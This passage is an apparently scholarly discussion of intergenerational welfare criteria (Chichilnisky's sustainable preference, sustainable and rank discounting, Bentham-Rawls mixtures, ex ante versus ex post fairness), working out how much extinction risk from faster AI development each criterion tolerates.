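Mathematicians call the tail term purely finitely additive because its weights add up across a finite number of separate groups of generations but not across infinitely many. With ordinary weights, the weight of a group is the sum of its members' weights, even if the group is infinite. In the tail term, each generation has a weight of 0, and so does any finite group, yet all generations together have a positive weight. For example, the long-run average gives no weight to any single generation but half the total weight to the even-numbered generations as a group.

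An analyst therefore cannot reproduce the tail term by adjusting the weights in a spreadsheet with one column per generation, and has to enter it separately. Chichilnisky likewise argues that a system with one price for each date can undervalue a resource that matters mainly in the very long run.

For streams that settle at a constant level, the tail term is that level multiplied by the tail's weight. Chichilnisky uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to extend the term to streams that never settle. The theorem guarantees that an extension exists but does not give a formula for it. In its general form the theorem depends on the axiom of choice, so nobody can write down a complete additive tail term, much as nobody can write down Svensson's rankings.

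Giving up additivity avoids this problem. Chichilnisky's existence proof uses the lower limit, the lowest level that a stream's utilities keep returning to or approaching forever. The lower limit is explicit and defined for every stream. She lists it as a typical purely finitely additive measure, but it is not additive. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) each have a lower limit of 0, while their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1, …), has a lower limit of 1. Using the lower limit instead of an additive measure makes no difference to FAST and SLOW, because utilities converge in all their outcomes.

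### The tolerated risk without a background hazard

An analyst must first multiply the discounted sum by 1 − β so that its weights add up to 1. At β = 0.55 and p = 0.10, the discounted part is 0.716 for FAST and 0.646 for SLOW. Long-run utility is 0.81 for FAST and 0.90 for SLOW, as before. FAST leads by 0.070 on the discounted part and trails by 0.09 on long-run utility, so SLOW ranks higher once long-run utility has more than 0.437 of the total weight.

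If θ is the tail's share, the tolerated risk is

p* = 0.119(1 − θ)/(0.495(1 − θ) + 0.9θ).

| Tail's share of the weight | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.1% |
| 0.10 | 20.0% |
| 0.25 | 15.0% |
| 0.50 | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0 |

Kitti (2018) provides an argument for the middle row in *Sustainable social choice under risk*, which extends the criterion to futures governed by chance. Kitti ranks sequences of probability distributions, one for each date, and finds that Chichilnisky's two-part form still holds. Kitti then adds a symmetry condition, which requires that if prospects are constant throughout the present, exchanging them with those of the distant future leaves welfare unchanged. Together with stationarity for the present and anonymity for the future, this condition makes welfare the sum of the discounted average and the long-run average of expected utility.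 The two averages have equal weight, so the tolerated risk is 8.5%.

Normalising the discounted sum greatly affects the tolerated risk. If an analyst adds long-run utility to the unnormalised sum, the tolerated risk is about 13% at β = 0.55. At β = 0.97 it is 1.30%, barely below the 1.34% tolerated under the discounted sum alone, whereas normalised equal weights give 0.66%.

### Why a background hazard removes the tail

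These results assume that humanity lasts for ever if it survives AI. With a background hazard of 3% per generation, the chance of reaching generation 100 under SLOW is about 5%, and the chance of lasting for ever is zero. In Kitti's terms, the long-run average depends on the share of time the world spends in each state, and a world that goes extinct spends all but a finite part of its time extinct. The tail term is therefore zero for both options, and the discounted part alone determines their ranking.

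With equal weights, the hazard raises the tolerated risk from 8.5% to 25.3%. This is higher than the 24.1% tolerated without any tail term, because the hazard also makes the near future less valuable. Even a hazard of one in a billion per generation, too small for anyone to detect, makes the tail term zero and nearly triples the tolerated risk, to 24.1%.

The far-future term has some effect if the extinction hazard falls fast enough to leave humanity a chance of lasting forever. Suppose that chance is 5% if humanity survives AI, and that the other dangers come too late to affect the discounted part. With equal weights on the two parts, the tolerated risk is then 22.1%. Chichilnisky's criterion gives an answer here, which extinction discounting cannot do, but the answer is close to an ordinary discounter's.

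Chichilnisky accepts that life on Earth will end and argues that her criterion is still a good guide for a long but finite future. She considers a renewable resource, such as a forest, that people value both for what they harvest and for the stock itself. Under a sustainable preference whose discount rate falls to zero, the best plan approaches the "green golden rule", the highest utility that the resource can sustain for ever. If a society instead weights all generations equally up to some final date, its best plan stays near that same level for more of the time the later that date is.

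The two approaches can therefore recommend similar long-run stocks but value a risk of extinction very differently. With equal weights up to generation 100, the largest acceptable risk in the running example is 0.44%, about a twentieth of the largest risk acceptable under the sustainable preference even without a background hazard. The tail term also has no effect on the plan when no positive level of consumption can continue for ever. For example, Chichilnisky reports a proof by Geoffrey Heal that, for a cake that does not grow, her criterion and the discounted sum recommend the same division.

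### Choosing the tail's weight

The axioms do not specify the tail's weight. In *Avoiding Extinction*, Chichilnisky (2009) proposes deriving it from a constraint on survival. Her theorem states that maximising a discounted sum while keeping long-run utility at or above some level K is equivalent to maximising a sustainable preference with no constraint. The tail weight that makes the two problems equivalent is the constraint's shadow price, which is the discounted welfare that people must give up for a little more long-run utility. For an endangered species, she describes this shadow price as the species' marginal utility at the point of extinction.

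The choice between FAST and SLOW implies an exchange rate between discounted welfare and long-run utility. At p = 0.10, switching from FAST to SLOW lowers discounted welfare by 0.070 and raises long-run utility by 0.09, so each unit of long-run utility gained means giving up 0.775 units of discounted welfare. If the weights have to add up to 1, this rate corresponds to a tail share of 0.437, the break-even share found above. At p = 0.01, the rate is 12.7 and the tail share is 0.927, because giving up the same early gains adds much less safety.

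The weight therefore depends on how much safety society insists on and what it gives up for that safety. A government that has decided to choose SLOW at a risk of 1% can work out the tail weight its decision implies, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it should insist on that safety. The equivalence also doesn't extend easily to risk. A rule requiring certain long-run survival rules out FAST at every positive p, whereas a sustainable preference with any tail share below 1 allows some risk.

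The proof is also weaker than the theorem's wording suggests. It treats endless time as a finite list of dates ending in infinity, then applies the standard method for constrained problems. But it extends time using the Stone–Čech compactification, which adds more points than there are real numbers, so the result is not a finite list. The argument is better read as an analogy with finite problems.

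### Sacrifices that are always put off

The tail term creates a different difficulty when people can choose the date of a sacrifice. Suppose every generation has 0.8, and one generation can drop to 0.3 so that everyone after it has 0.9. With β = 0.55 and equal weights, the possible plans score as follows.

| Generation that makes the sacrifice | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.803 |
| 2 | 0.824 |
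| 10 | 0.8498 |
| None | 0.800 |

The tail gains 0.1 no matter when the sacrifice happens, while the discounted loss from the sacrifice shrinks with every generation of delay. The scores rise toward 0.85 without reaching it, so every plan that includes the sacrifice is worse than one that makes it a generation later. Never making the sacrifice is worse than leaving it to generation 1.

Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, prove that no best plan exists in the standard model of economic growth either. In that model, a society divides its output between consumption and adding to a stock of capital or a natural resource. A plan that ends at the stock favoured by the discounted sum can be improved by following it for a long time and then building up a larger stock, while a plan that ends elsewhere can be improved by following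 the plan that maximises the discounted sum for longer before switching. Figuieres and Tidball, in *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource*, report the same result for renewable resources.

In *Avoiding Extinction*, Chichilnisky states that a best plan always exists if there is a common limit on how much utility can vary along a path. The sacrifice above is a counterexample. Along every path, utility drops by 0.5 once and rises by 0.6 once, yet no plan is best.

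Chichilnisky had found another solution in 1997, at least for renewable resources: let the discount rate fall to zero over time. As evidence that people discount this way, she cites experiments in which they used annual rates of about 15% for periods of up to five years, 10% for ten years, 5% for thirty to fifty years and 2% for a century. But rates that fall over a hundred years are little evidence of how much anyone values the infinite future, and falling rates bring back the reversals that Ramsey warned about.

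With a tail term, plans can reverse even if the discount factor is constant. When generation 10 becomes the present, its own weight rises to the weight generation 0 had, while the tail's weight stays the same. Generation 0 might plan for generation 10 to make the sacrifice, but generation 10 will value acting immediately at 0.765 and leaving the sacrifice to generation 11 at 0.803, so it will leave it. Every later generation will do the same, so nobody ever makes the sacrifice.

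The first problem does not arise in the choice between FAST and SLOW, because generation 0 has only these two options and one must be at least as good as the other. The second problem could affect any safety measure that several successive generations have to maintain.

Figuières and Tidball respond by considering only mixtures of the discounted plan and the golden rule plan, which aims for the highest level of well-being that can last. This excludes endless postponement, but a planner who can in fact postpone still needs a reason not to.

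Asheim and Ekeland instead assume that each generation applies the criterion for itself and correctly predicts what its successors will do. They look for rules that no generation wants to break, given that later ones will follow them. Ekeland, Long and Zhou had found a continuum of such rules in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations* (2015). Asheim and Ekeland narrow these down to essentially one by supposing that every generation picks a rule that is almost the best available to it and expects its successors to do the same.

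The outcome depends on how productive the stock is. With a discount rate of 2% a year and equal weights, a society whose stock returns more than 2% builds it up until the return has fallen to 2%. The discounted sum alone recommends the same, so the tail term makes no difference. If the stock returns between 1% and 2%, the society keeps it as it is, and if it returns less than 1%, the society runs it down until the return has risen to 1%. In both cases, a discounter would run it down until the return reached 2%. The society conserves more because each generation understands that taking a little extra would lead its successors to settle permanently at a lower stock.

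Asheim and Ekeland find this attractive because it protects later generations from becoming poorer without requiring unlimited saving to make them richer. They also raise what is probably the most serious objection to the criterion apart from the background hazard. The discounted part protects the near future and the tail protects the infinite future, but almost every generation will live in between.

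In the running example with equal weights, generations 4 to 1,000,000 together have less than 5% of the total weight. Suppose a policy raised generation 0's utility by 0.19 and reduced the utility of each of those later generations from 0.90 to 0, with a full recovery afterwards. Under the criterion, this would be an improvement, even though lives would have nothing good in them for 30 million years.

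### Results from a climate model

Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017), in *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, applied the criterion to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. A computer can't run the model forever, so they used utility in 2200 in place of the infinite future. They weighted the discounted sum by α and utility in 2200 by 1 − α. Asheim and Ekeland instead use α for the weight on the tail.

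The table gives the warming above pre-industrial levels under the best policy, with Nordhaus's estimate of climate damage and his discount rate of 1.5% a year except where stated.

| Weight on the discounted sum | Weight on the year 2200 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | About 3.5°C |
| 59/60 | 1/60 | About 3.5°C |
| One billionth | Nearly 1 | Slightly lower after 2155 |
| One ten-billionth | Nearly 1 | About 2.5°C |
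| One hundred-billionth | Nearly 1 | About 1°C |
| 1, without discounting | 0 | About 2.5°C |

In the second-to-last mixed case, the best policy is close to what the planner would choose without discounting. In the last, the best policy ends all emissions by 2015, as it would if only the final year counted.

The final year seems to need more than 99.9999999% of the weight to make much difference. Botzen and colleagues point to how the model specifies utility and climate damage, and to the number of generations in the discounted sum. Discounting can't explain it, since at 1.5% a year utility in 2200 still has more than 5% of today's weight. They don't recommend any of these weights. The result mainly shows that a tail weight has meaning only relative to the scales of the two terms, and that a weight from one model can't be used directly in another.

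Asheim and Ekeland criticised an earlier version of this work for letting the model's last period stand for the infinite future and for ignoring time inconsistency. Botzen and colleagues answer the first criticism by saying that people always make climate decisions with a finite horizon in mind. A finite date also keeps the final term from vanishing when there is a background hazard, an advantage they do not mention. With a hazard of 3% per generation, β = 0.55 and equal weights, the tolerated risk for FAST is 10.4% if generation 10 stands for the far future and 23.1% if generation 100 does, because humanity will probably have died out by then anyway. In the base case, where p is 0.10, FAST wins with either date, but with generation 10 the margin is less than half a percentage point of risk.

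## Hybrid criteria that protect poorer future generations

Chichilnisky's criterion weights generations by date, so most of them get almost no weight. Other economists have kept the discounted sum but made it also depend on how well off each generation is. Under their criteria, a poor generation still doesn't have to sacrifice much for richer successors, but a rich one can't so easily use the discount rate to justify leaving its successors poorer.

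### When the present is better off than the future

Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra proposed sustainable discounted utilitarianism in 2010. It works like ordinary discounting as long as the present is no better off than the future. If the present is better off, it gets no weight at all. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, state the rule in two parts:

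W₀ = (1 − β)u₀ + βW₁ if u₀ ≤ W₁

W₀ = W₁ if u₀ > W₁

Here W₁ is the future's welfare level, the score of the stream that begins with generation 1. The same rule gives W₁ from u₁ and W₂, and so on. The score of a constant stream equals the utility of each generation in it, so an analyst can start where utilities become constant and work back to the present.

In the stream (0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, …) with β = 0.5, the score from generation 2 onwards is 0.8. Generation 1 has only 0.4, so it gets its usual weight, and W₁ is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Generation 0 has 0.7, which is more than 0.6, so it gets no weight and the whole stream scores 0.6. Ordinary discounting gives 0.65. Generation 0 loses its weight even though only one of its successors is poorer, because the rule compares it with the future's overall welfare level.

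This comparison makes sense only if the weights add up to 1. With the unnormalised sum, a constant 0.6 would score 1.2, so the present would look poorer than a future exactly like it.

The main axiom behind the rule is Hammond equity for the future, which Asheim, Mitra and Bertil Tungodden introduced. It compares two streams in which the present is better off than a constant future. If one stream has a better-off future and a worse-off present than the other, it must be at least as good. For example, (0.5, 0.31, 0.31, …) must be at least as good as (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, …). Discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.5 ranks the first stream lower, scoring them at 0.405 and 0.60, while the new rule scores them at 0.31 and 0.30.

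Dietz and Asheim defend the axiom by arguing that the sacrifice raises the undiscounted total, since every later generation gains, and narrows the gap between rich and poor. Utilitarians and egalitarians can therefore both support it. When the future is richer than the present, a sacrifice raises the total but widens the gap, so Dietz and Asheim consider a trade-off reasonable in that case.

Accepting the axiom means giving up part of Koopmans's separability. *Justifying social discounting* (Zuber and Asheim, 2011) illustrates why someone might want to. One could prefer consumption of (1, 4, 5, 5, …) to (2, 2, 5, 5, …), yet not prefer (1, 4, 2, 2, …) to (2, 2, 2, 2, …), even though the first two generations face the same choice in both pairs. In the second pair, moving from (2, 2, 2, 2, …) to (1, 4, 2, 2, …) would make the first generation the poorest in history in order to make the second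 the richest.

The rule also avoids maximin's result that a poor society stays poor. If capital is productive enough, society saves and grows just as it would under discounted utilitarianism. If capital is less productive, discounting would run it down and leave later generations poorer, while the new rule keeps consumption constant. Asheim reports a similar pattern in Solow's economy with an exhaustible resource, where the rule allows growth while the economy is highly productive, then protects later generations from the decline that discounting would bring.

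### Discounting by rank instead of date

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism still violates anonymity. Swapping the first two utilities in the example gives (0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, …), which scores 0.575 instead of 0.6. Zuber and Asheim remove this dependence on dates by sorting the generations from worst off to best off before discounting:

W = (1 − β)(u₍₁₎ + βu₍₂₎ + β²u₍₃₎ + …)

The worst-off generation has utility u₍₁₎, the second worst-off has u₍₂₎, and so on. At β = 0.5, the worst-off generation gets half of the total weight, whether it lives now or in a thousand years. Both versions of the example score 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.575.

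Some streams can't be sorted this way. In (1, 0, 0, …), the generation with 1 would have to come after infinitely many others. Zuber and Asheim solve this with the lower limit that Chichilnisky also used. Only generations below that long-run level can affect the score. If finitely many generations fall below it, an analyst can reduce every higher utility to the lower limit and then sort. This turns (1, 0, 0, …) into a stream of zeros, which scores 0.

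Rank discounting satisfies even full anonymity, so it has to violate Pareto somewhere. Zuber and Asheim give a striking case:

(1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …)

(1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …)

Every generation is worse off in the second stream, but the two streams contain the same utilities in a different order, so the criterion ranks them equally. Pareto does hold among streams that can be sorted. In such streams, only finitely many generations are poorer than any given one, so a gain to that generation always counts.

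Both criteria agree with ordinary discounting on any utility stream that never falls. The future's welfare level is an average of later utilities, so it can't be below the present's utility if nobody later is worse off. The first part of the sustainable rule therefore applies at every step and gives the ordinary discounted sum. Under rank discounting, the generations are already ordered from worst off to best off, so their ranks match their dates.

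The sustainable rule doesn't always depart from discounting when well-being falls from one generation to the next. At β = 0.5, it gives (0.5, 0.7, 0.65, 0.9, 0.9, …) its ordinary discounted score of 0.619, because generation 1 is still worse off than the welfare level of the future after it, 0.775. Rank discounting puts generation 2 ahead of generation 1 and gives a slightly lower score, 0.613.

Under rank discounting, a lower β expresses stronger aversion to inequality and reduces the weight of later generations only if they are richer. If they are poorer, the discount rate on consumption can become negative. Suppose consumption falls by 1% a year for a century and then jumps back above today's level, with each year as a separate generation. With δ = 2% and η = 1, the standard formula gives a rate of 2 − 1 = 1%, so £1 of extra consumption at the low point is worth about 37p today. Under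 rank discounting, the hundred poorer years all rank before the present, which reverses the sign of δ. The rate becomes −2 − 1 = −3%, and the same £1 is worth about £20 today.

Zuber and Asheim conclude that a society strongly averse to inequality should favour the gradual climate policy associated with Nordhaus if its descendants will be richer anyway, but strong action if climate change will leave them poorer. The disagreement over climate policy is then partly about who will be poor, which economists can investigate, and less about how much extra weight people should get for living earlier.

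### Adding the worst-off generation to the discounted sum

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2009), in *A mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion for intergenerational equity*, take a simpler approach. They replace Chichilnisky's tail term with the utility of the worst-off generation:

W = (1 − θ) × discounted sum + θ × lowest utility

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1. One reason for choosing this form is that Chichilnisky's criterion often has no best plan. Unlike the tail term in that criterion, the minimum responds to poverty at any date.

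In the working-paper version, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007) justify the mixture by returning to Rawls's family lines. A family line resembles one long-lived person, who may reasonably discount their own later consumption. It also consists of separate people, the poorest of whom have a special claim. This argument gives a reason to include both terms in the criterion, but no method for choosing θ. It also justifies discounting between generations by analogy with a single life, which critics such as Ramsey would reject.

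Their simulations apply the mixture to a case where people value both harvesting a renewable resource and the stock that remains. With θ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 5%, one society starts with half the stock that a discounter would eventually reach. The table compares the first generation's harvest with the discounter's long-run harvest.

| Criterion | First generation's harvest | What happens to the stock |
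|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 43% | Grows to the discounter's long-run level |
| Equal mixture | About 50% | Grows to the same level, more slowly at first |
| Maximin | Just under 60% | Stays where it started |

Under the mixture, utility stays constant for about 18 generations and then rises. The society escapes poverty, but its earliest generations give up less than they would under discounted utilitarianism.

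In another simulation, society starts with four times the discounter's long-run stock. The discounter lets early generations harvest heavily, which runs the stock down. The mixture also allows large early harvests, but the stock stops falling after about 120 generations, with 80% more left than under discounting. Welfare from then on is 7.5% higher than in the discounter's long run. *The MBR intertemporal choice criterion and Rawls’ just savings principle* proves more generally that the gap between the richest and poorest generations is smaller under the mixture than under discounting.

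### FAST and SLOW when later generations live but are poorer

These criteria were designed for declines that leave future people alive but worse off. Suppose FAST can't cause extinction, but from generation 10 onwards, 300 years from now, it permanently lowers utility from 0.90 to 0.65. With discounting at β = 0.55, the decline reduces FAST's normalised score only from 0.765 to 0.764, still well above SLOW's 0.646.

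The sustainable rule gives no weight to generations 1 to 9 because they are better off than their successors. FAST then scores 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.628, and SLOW ranks higher. Rank discounting gives the same result. Both criteria rank SLOW higher whenever the long-run level under FAST is below about 0.68, no matter how late the decline begins.

The equal mixture is much less protective. Generation 0 remains the worst off at 0.60, so the minimum doesn't change when later generations fall to 0.65. The mixture switches to SLOW only if they fall below about 0.38. It protects the poorest generation, while the other two criteria also respond when a rich society becomes less rich.

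### FAST and SLOW with a risk of extinction

The original example enters missing generations at 0. The SLOW stream never falls, and neither does the FAST stream if humanity survives, so the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria give them the same scores as discounted utilitarianism, 0.646 and 0.765. The scores differ only for the extinction stream, (0.60, 0, 0, …). Discounted utilitarianism scores it at 0.27, because generation 0 still gets 0.60 before extinction, while the other two criteria score it at 0.

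The tolerated risk is therefore (0.765 − 0.646)/0.765 = 15.6%, compared with 24.1% under discounting. For the equal mixture, the scores are 0.573 for SLOW, 0.683 for FAST if humanity survives and 0.135 if it doesn't, so the tolerated risk is 20.0%. This calculation normalises the discounted sum, which Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long's formula doesn't require. Without normalising, the tolerated risk is 21.5%. All three criteria still rank FAST above SLOW in the base case, where p is 0.10.

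The results change considerably with the discount rate.

| Rate per year | β | Discounting | Sustainable or rank-discounted | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.13 | No limit | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| 2% | 0.55 | 24.1% | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| 1.5% | 0.64 | 18.3% | 13.3% | 17.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.86 | 6.5% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Under the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria, the acceptable risk in this example is at most 19.5% at any discount rate. These criteria give future generations meaningful protection when an analyst discounts utilities at 7%, but add almost none at Stern's 0.1%, because generation 0's weight is then only 3% and removing it from the extinction outcome changes little.

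Adding the minimum to the discounted sum can make an analyst less cautious. Maximin alone permits a risk of up to 16.7%, so the mixture raises the tolerated risk for anyone who would otherwise accept less. In the example, this happens at discount rates below about 1.4% a year. Adding the minimum therefore won't necessarily protect later generations further if the analyst already gives them substantial weight.

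### The protection depends on the zeros

These tolerated risks are lower only because the analysis treats nonexistent generations as poor. If an analyst assigns those generations a higher level, the figures at β = 0.55 change as follows.

| Level entered for a missing generation | Discounting | Sustainable or rank-discounted | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.1% | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.4% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
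| 0.40 | 43.4% | 32.7% | 46.2% |
| 0.60, or left out | 72.3% | 72.3% | No limit |

In the last row, extinction no longer counts as a fall in utility, so the first two columns match. The mixture, like maximin, ranks FAST higher even if extinction is certain.

Leaving out missing generations means averaging over only the generations that exist, which also sharply raised the tolerated risk under extinction discounting. Dietz and Asheim's formula for changing populations takes such an average, with discounted weights. The formula is reasonable when population varies moderately, but after extinction under FAST it would give 0.60, the value for generation 0. An analyst who used it to model extinction could raise the tolerated risk from 15.6% to 72.3% without noticing.

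The case for Hammond equity for the future also weakens when extinction is involved, because it rests on transferring welfare from a rich generation to a poorer one, and extinction leaves no poorer generation to receive it. One can still count extinction as a very great loss, but the usual argument for helping the poor doesn't show that these criteria measure that loss correctly.

With a background hazard, the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria score every policy at 0, as maximin does, so they cannot rank policies. The mixture reduces to its discounted part, which allows a risk of 25.3% when the hazard is 3% per generation.

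An analyst can make the sustainable criterion usable again by choosing a final generation and treating its utility as permanent. The tolerated risk then returns to 15.6%, but histories in which humanity dies out before that generation still score 0, however good they were. *Evaluating intergenerational risks* (Asheim and Zuber, 2016) instead extends rank discounting to people who may or may not exist.

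### Climate policy when consumption might fall

Dietz and Asheim tested the sustainable rule in the 2007 version of Nordhaus's DICE model. Without climate damage, the model projects consumption per person growing from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and more than $80,000 in 2205. The rule can depart from discounting only if consumption falls at some point, so the result depends on whether climate change could reverse this growth.

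They drew random values for eight uncertain quantities, including productivity growth, future population and the cost of clean technology, and repeated this 1,000 times. They also assumed a higher risk of extreme warming than Nordhaus had, with a 3% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by at least 6.3°C, compared with about 0.1% in his version. Their damage estimates also rise faster at high temperatures. In a very pessimistic draw, 6°C of warming destroys half of output, a loss that would take about 18°C under Nordhaus's formula.

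Even with these changes, the chance that consumption falls from one decade to the next is small. It is nearly the same under every policy until the end of this century. After that, it rises significantly if emissions continue unchecked but stays roughly steady if governments cut them.

The table shows the expected gain from two limits on carbon dioxide, compared with no new climate policy. Dietz and Asheim measure this gain as a change in the constant level of consumption that would be as good as the whole consumption stream. They discount utility at 2% a year and set η to 2.

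| Limit on carbon dioxide | Sustainable rule | Ordinary discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 560 parts per million | +4.70% | +0.20% |
| 420 parts per million | +3.83% | −0.67% |

The stricter limit is a mistake under discounted utilitarianism but clearly worthwhile under the sustainable rule. The two criteria agree at a discount rate of zero. As the rate rises towards 5%, the gain from either limit eventually becomes negative under discounting but stays positive under the sustainable rule.

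A few extreme draws produce most of this difference. Under the sustainable rule, the gain from the looser limit is 0.72% or less in 95% of draws, so gains in the remaining 5% must average at least 80% to bring the overall average to 4.70%. The result is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about very high temperatures, where Dietz and Asheim acknowledge that economists are largely guessing. But emissions leave later people much poorer in these cases, so a criterion meant to protect those people should respond strongly.

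Dietz and Asheim also calculated the best policy under each criterion. The best policy under the sustainable rule cuts emissions at least as much as the one under discounting in every period, and considerably more in the second half of this century and in the next. Annual emissions still rise for at least a hundred years under both. At a 2% discount rate, the sustainable rule still allows early generations to leave much of the emissions cutting to later, richer ones.

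If growth is certain to continue, the sustainable rule ranks policies just as discounted utilitarianism does. For example, if a policy lowers generation 10's utility from 0.90 to 0.80 but still leaves every generation at least as well off as the one before, the rule discounts that loss at the usual rate. Anyone who thinks a harm to a prosperous generation should count equally whenever it occurs will find this inadequate.

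Average consumption can also rise while some people become poorer. Dietz and Asheim mention that this could happen in farming regions in Africa and on low-lying coasts in Asia. Applying the rule to each group separately would give such losses more weight. The same would be true if AI made most people richer but left some groups permanently worse off.

### Ignoring a well-off present

The criteria that give later generations the strongest protection ignore the welfare of the present generation when it is richer. The sustainable rule and rank discounting each give a score of 0.5 to both (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …), although the second lowers generation 0's welfare by a third and benefits no one else.

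An analyst could use the discounted sum to break ties, but this solves only the problem of pure waste. Both criteria would still rank it as an improvement if generation 0 fell from 0.9 to 0.51 and every later generation rose from 0.5 to 0.5001. Without discounting, those gains outweigh the loss over an endless future, which is part of the argument for the axiom. Over a hundred generations, they add up to only 0.01, against a loss of 0.39. The claim that utilitarians should welcome every such sacrifice therefore has much less support if the future is long but finite.

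Extinction makes the problem starker. If an asteroid were certain to end humanity after generation 0, both criteria would give every policy a score of 0, so they would rank a good life for the last generation equally with one barely worth living.

### Plans that later generations want to change

When outcomes are certain, the sustainable rule is consistent over time, because each generation builds on the score that the next generation would calculate. Risk can break this consistency. Dietz and Asheim compare two policies, rescaled here to utilities from 0 to 1. The safe policy gives everyone 0.2. The risky policy gives generations 0 to 2 the same 0.2, then gives all later generations either 1 or 0, with equal probability.

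At β = 0.5, the expected score of the risky policy depends on who calculates it.

| Generation making the choice | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Generation 0 chooses the safe policy, but generation 2 would switch to the risky one despite having learned nothing. If the gamble fails, the rule gives no weight to the generations that lived before the failure. In that case, generation 0 disregards three generations' welfare, while generation 2 disregards only its own. An ordinary discounter would prefer the risky policy all along. A government that used the sustainable rule to postpone a dangerous AI system could expect a later government to approve the system under the same rule, even if it was no safer.

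Counting the welfare of past generations would restore consistency, but decisions today would then depend on how well off those generations were. Dietz and Asheim think this may be unattractive.

Rank discounting can be inconsistent over time even without risk. Suppose generation 0 has 0.4. Plan A gives the next two generations 0.2 and 0.8, and Plan B gives them 0.3 and 0.5. Under both plans, everyone afterwards has 0.9. At β = 0.5, generation 0 ranks B higher, by 0.425 to 0.413. Once generation 0 has died, generation 1 no longer counts it and ranks A higher, by 0.525 to 0.50. Including generation 0 moves the better-off of the next two generations from second-worst to third-worst, which halves the value of raising it from 0.5 to 0.8.

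This reversal doesn't occur in every economy. *Sustainable growth* (Asheim, 2016) compares growth models in which rank discounting selects plans that later generations would keep. A government choosing between a few fixed policies can't assume this, so it should check whether the ranking would change when the next generation makes the same calculation.

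## Fairness before or after the risk is resolved

The sustainable and rank-discounted criteria tolerate less extinction risk than ordinary discounting because the calculation so far scores each outcome of FAST separately and then averages the scores. Averaging each generation's utility first and then scoring the resulting stream removes most of this difference.

Economists apply an ex post criterion by evaluating how welfare is distributed in each outcome and then averaging those evaluations. They apply an ex ante criterion by first calculating each person's expected utility and then evaluating how those expected utilities are distributed.

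### How the order changes the tolerated risk

At p = 0.10, averaging each generation's utility over the possible outcomes first turns FAST into the stream (0.60, 0.81, 0.81, …). Its lowest utility is 0.60, the same as if extinction were impossible, so a risk of this size doesn't affect how ex ante maximin evaluates FAST. Ex ante maximin ranks FAST above SLOW until p reaches 4/9, where the later generations' expected utility, 0.9(1 − p), falls to the 0.50 that generation 0 has under SLOW.

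The table compares the two orders, with β = 0.55 where a criterion discounts and missing generations entered at 0.

| Criterion | Tolerated risk, ex ante | Tolerated risk, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Sustainable or rank-discounted | 24.1% | 15.6% |
| Equal mixture with the minimum | 37.2% | 20.0% |
| Maximin | 44.4% | 16.7% |

The sustainable rule differs from ordinary discounting only when utility falls at some point. Utility falls to 0 in the extinction stream, but the stream of averages falls only if p is above one-third. When p is one-third or lower, the ex ante version therefore gives the same result as ordinary discounting.

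At p = 0.20, maximin ranks FAST above SLOW ex ante (0.60 to 0.50) but SLOW above FAST ex post (0.50 to 0.48). A report of a maximin result is therefore incomplete unless it says whether the analyst took the expectation or the minimum first, since the order can change the ranking.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

Discounted utilitarianism gives the same figure whether it is applied before the risk is resolved (ex ante) or after (ex post), because it adds up utilities. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that, under standard assumptions, only criteria of this kind avoid the choice between ex ante and ex post. If society ranks gambles by the expected value of a social score, and also respects everyone's expected utility, the score must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

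Suppose a planner is choosing between two plans for Ann and Bob. Under the first, each has a utility of 0.4 for certain. Under the second, a coin toss gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0. Each has an expected utility of 0.4 under both plans, so a planner who respects their prospects must treat the plans as equally good. Suppose the planner also scores each plan by the average score of its possible outcomes and doesn't care who wins the toss. Then one person at 0.8 and the other at 0 must score the same as both at 0.4, so the planner can't object to inequality.

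Peter Diamond objected to the theorem in 1967 using a third plan, in which Ann gets the 0.8 without a coin toss. An impartial planner who looks only at final utilities is indifferent between this plan and the toss, since one person ends up with 0.8 and the other with 0 either way. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob "a fair shake".

| Plan | Expected utilities | Final utilities |
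|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the prize | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Equal shares | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

A utilitarian ranks all three plans equally. An ex ante egalitarian ranks the first plan below the other two, while an ex post egalitarian ranks the plan with equal shares above the other two. Many people would rank the first plan worst, the second better and the third best, which neither kind of egalitarian does.

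The philosopher John Broome replied to Diamond that losing a fair toss may be better for Bob than never having had a chance. If so, Bob's final utility should include that difference. But *Fairness and risk attitudes* points out that this reply doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether any redescription avoids contradictions.

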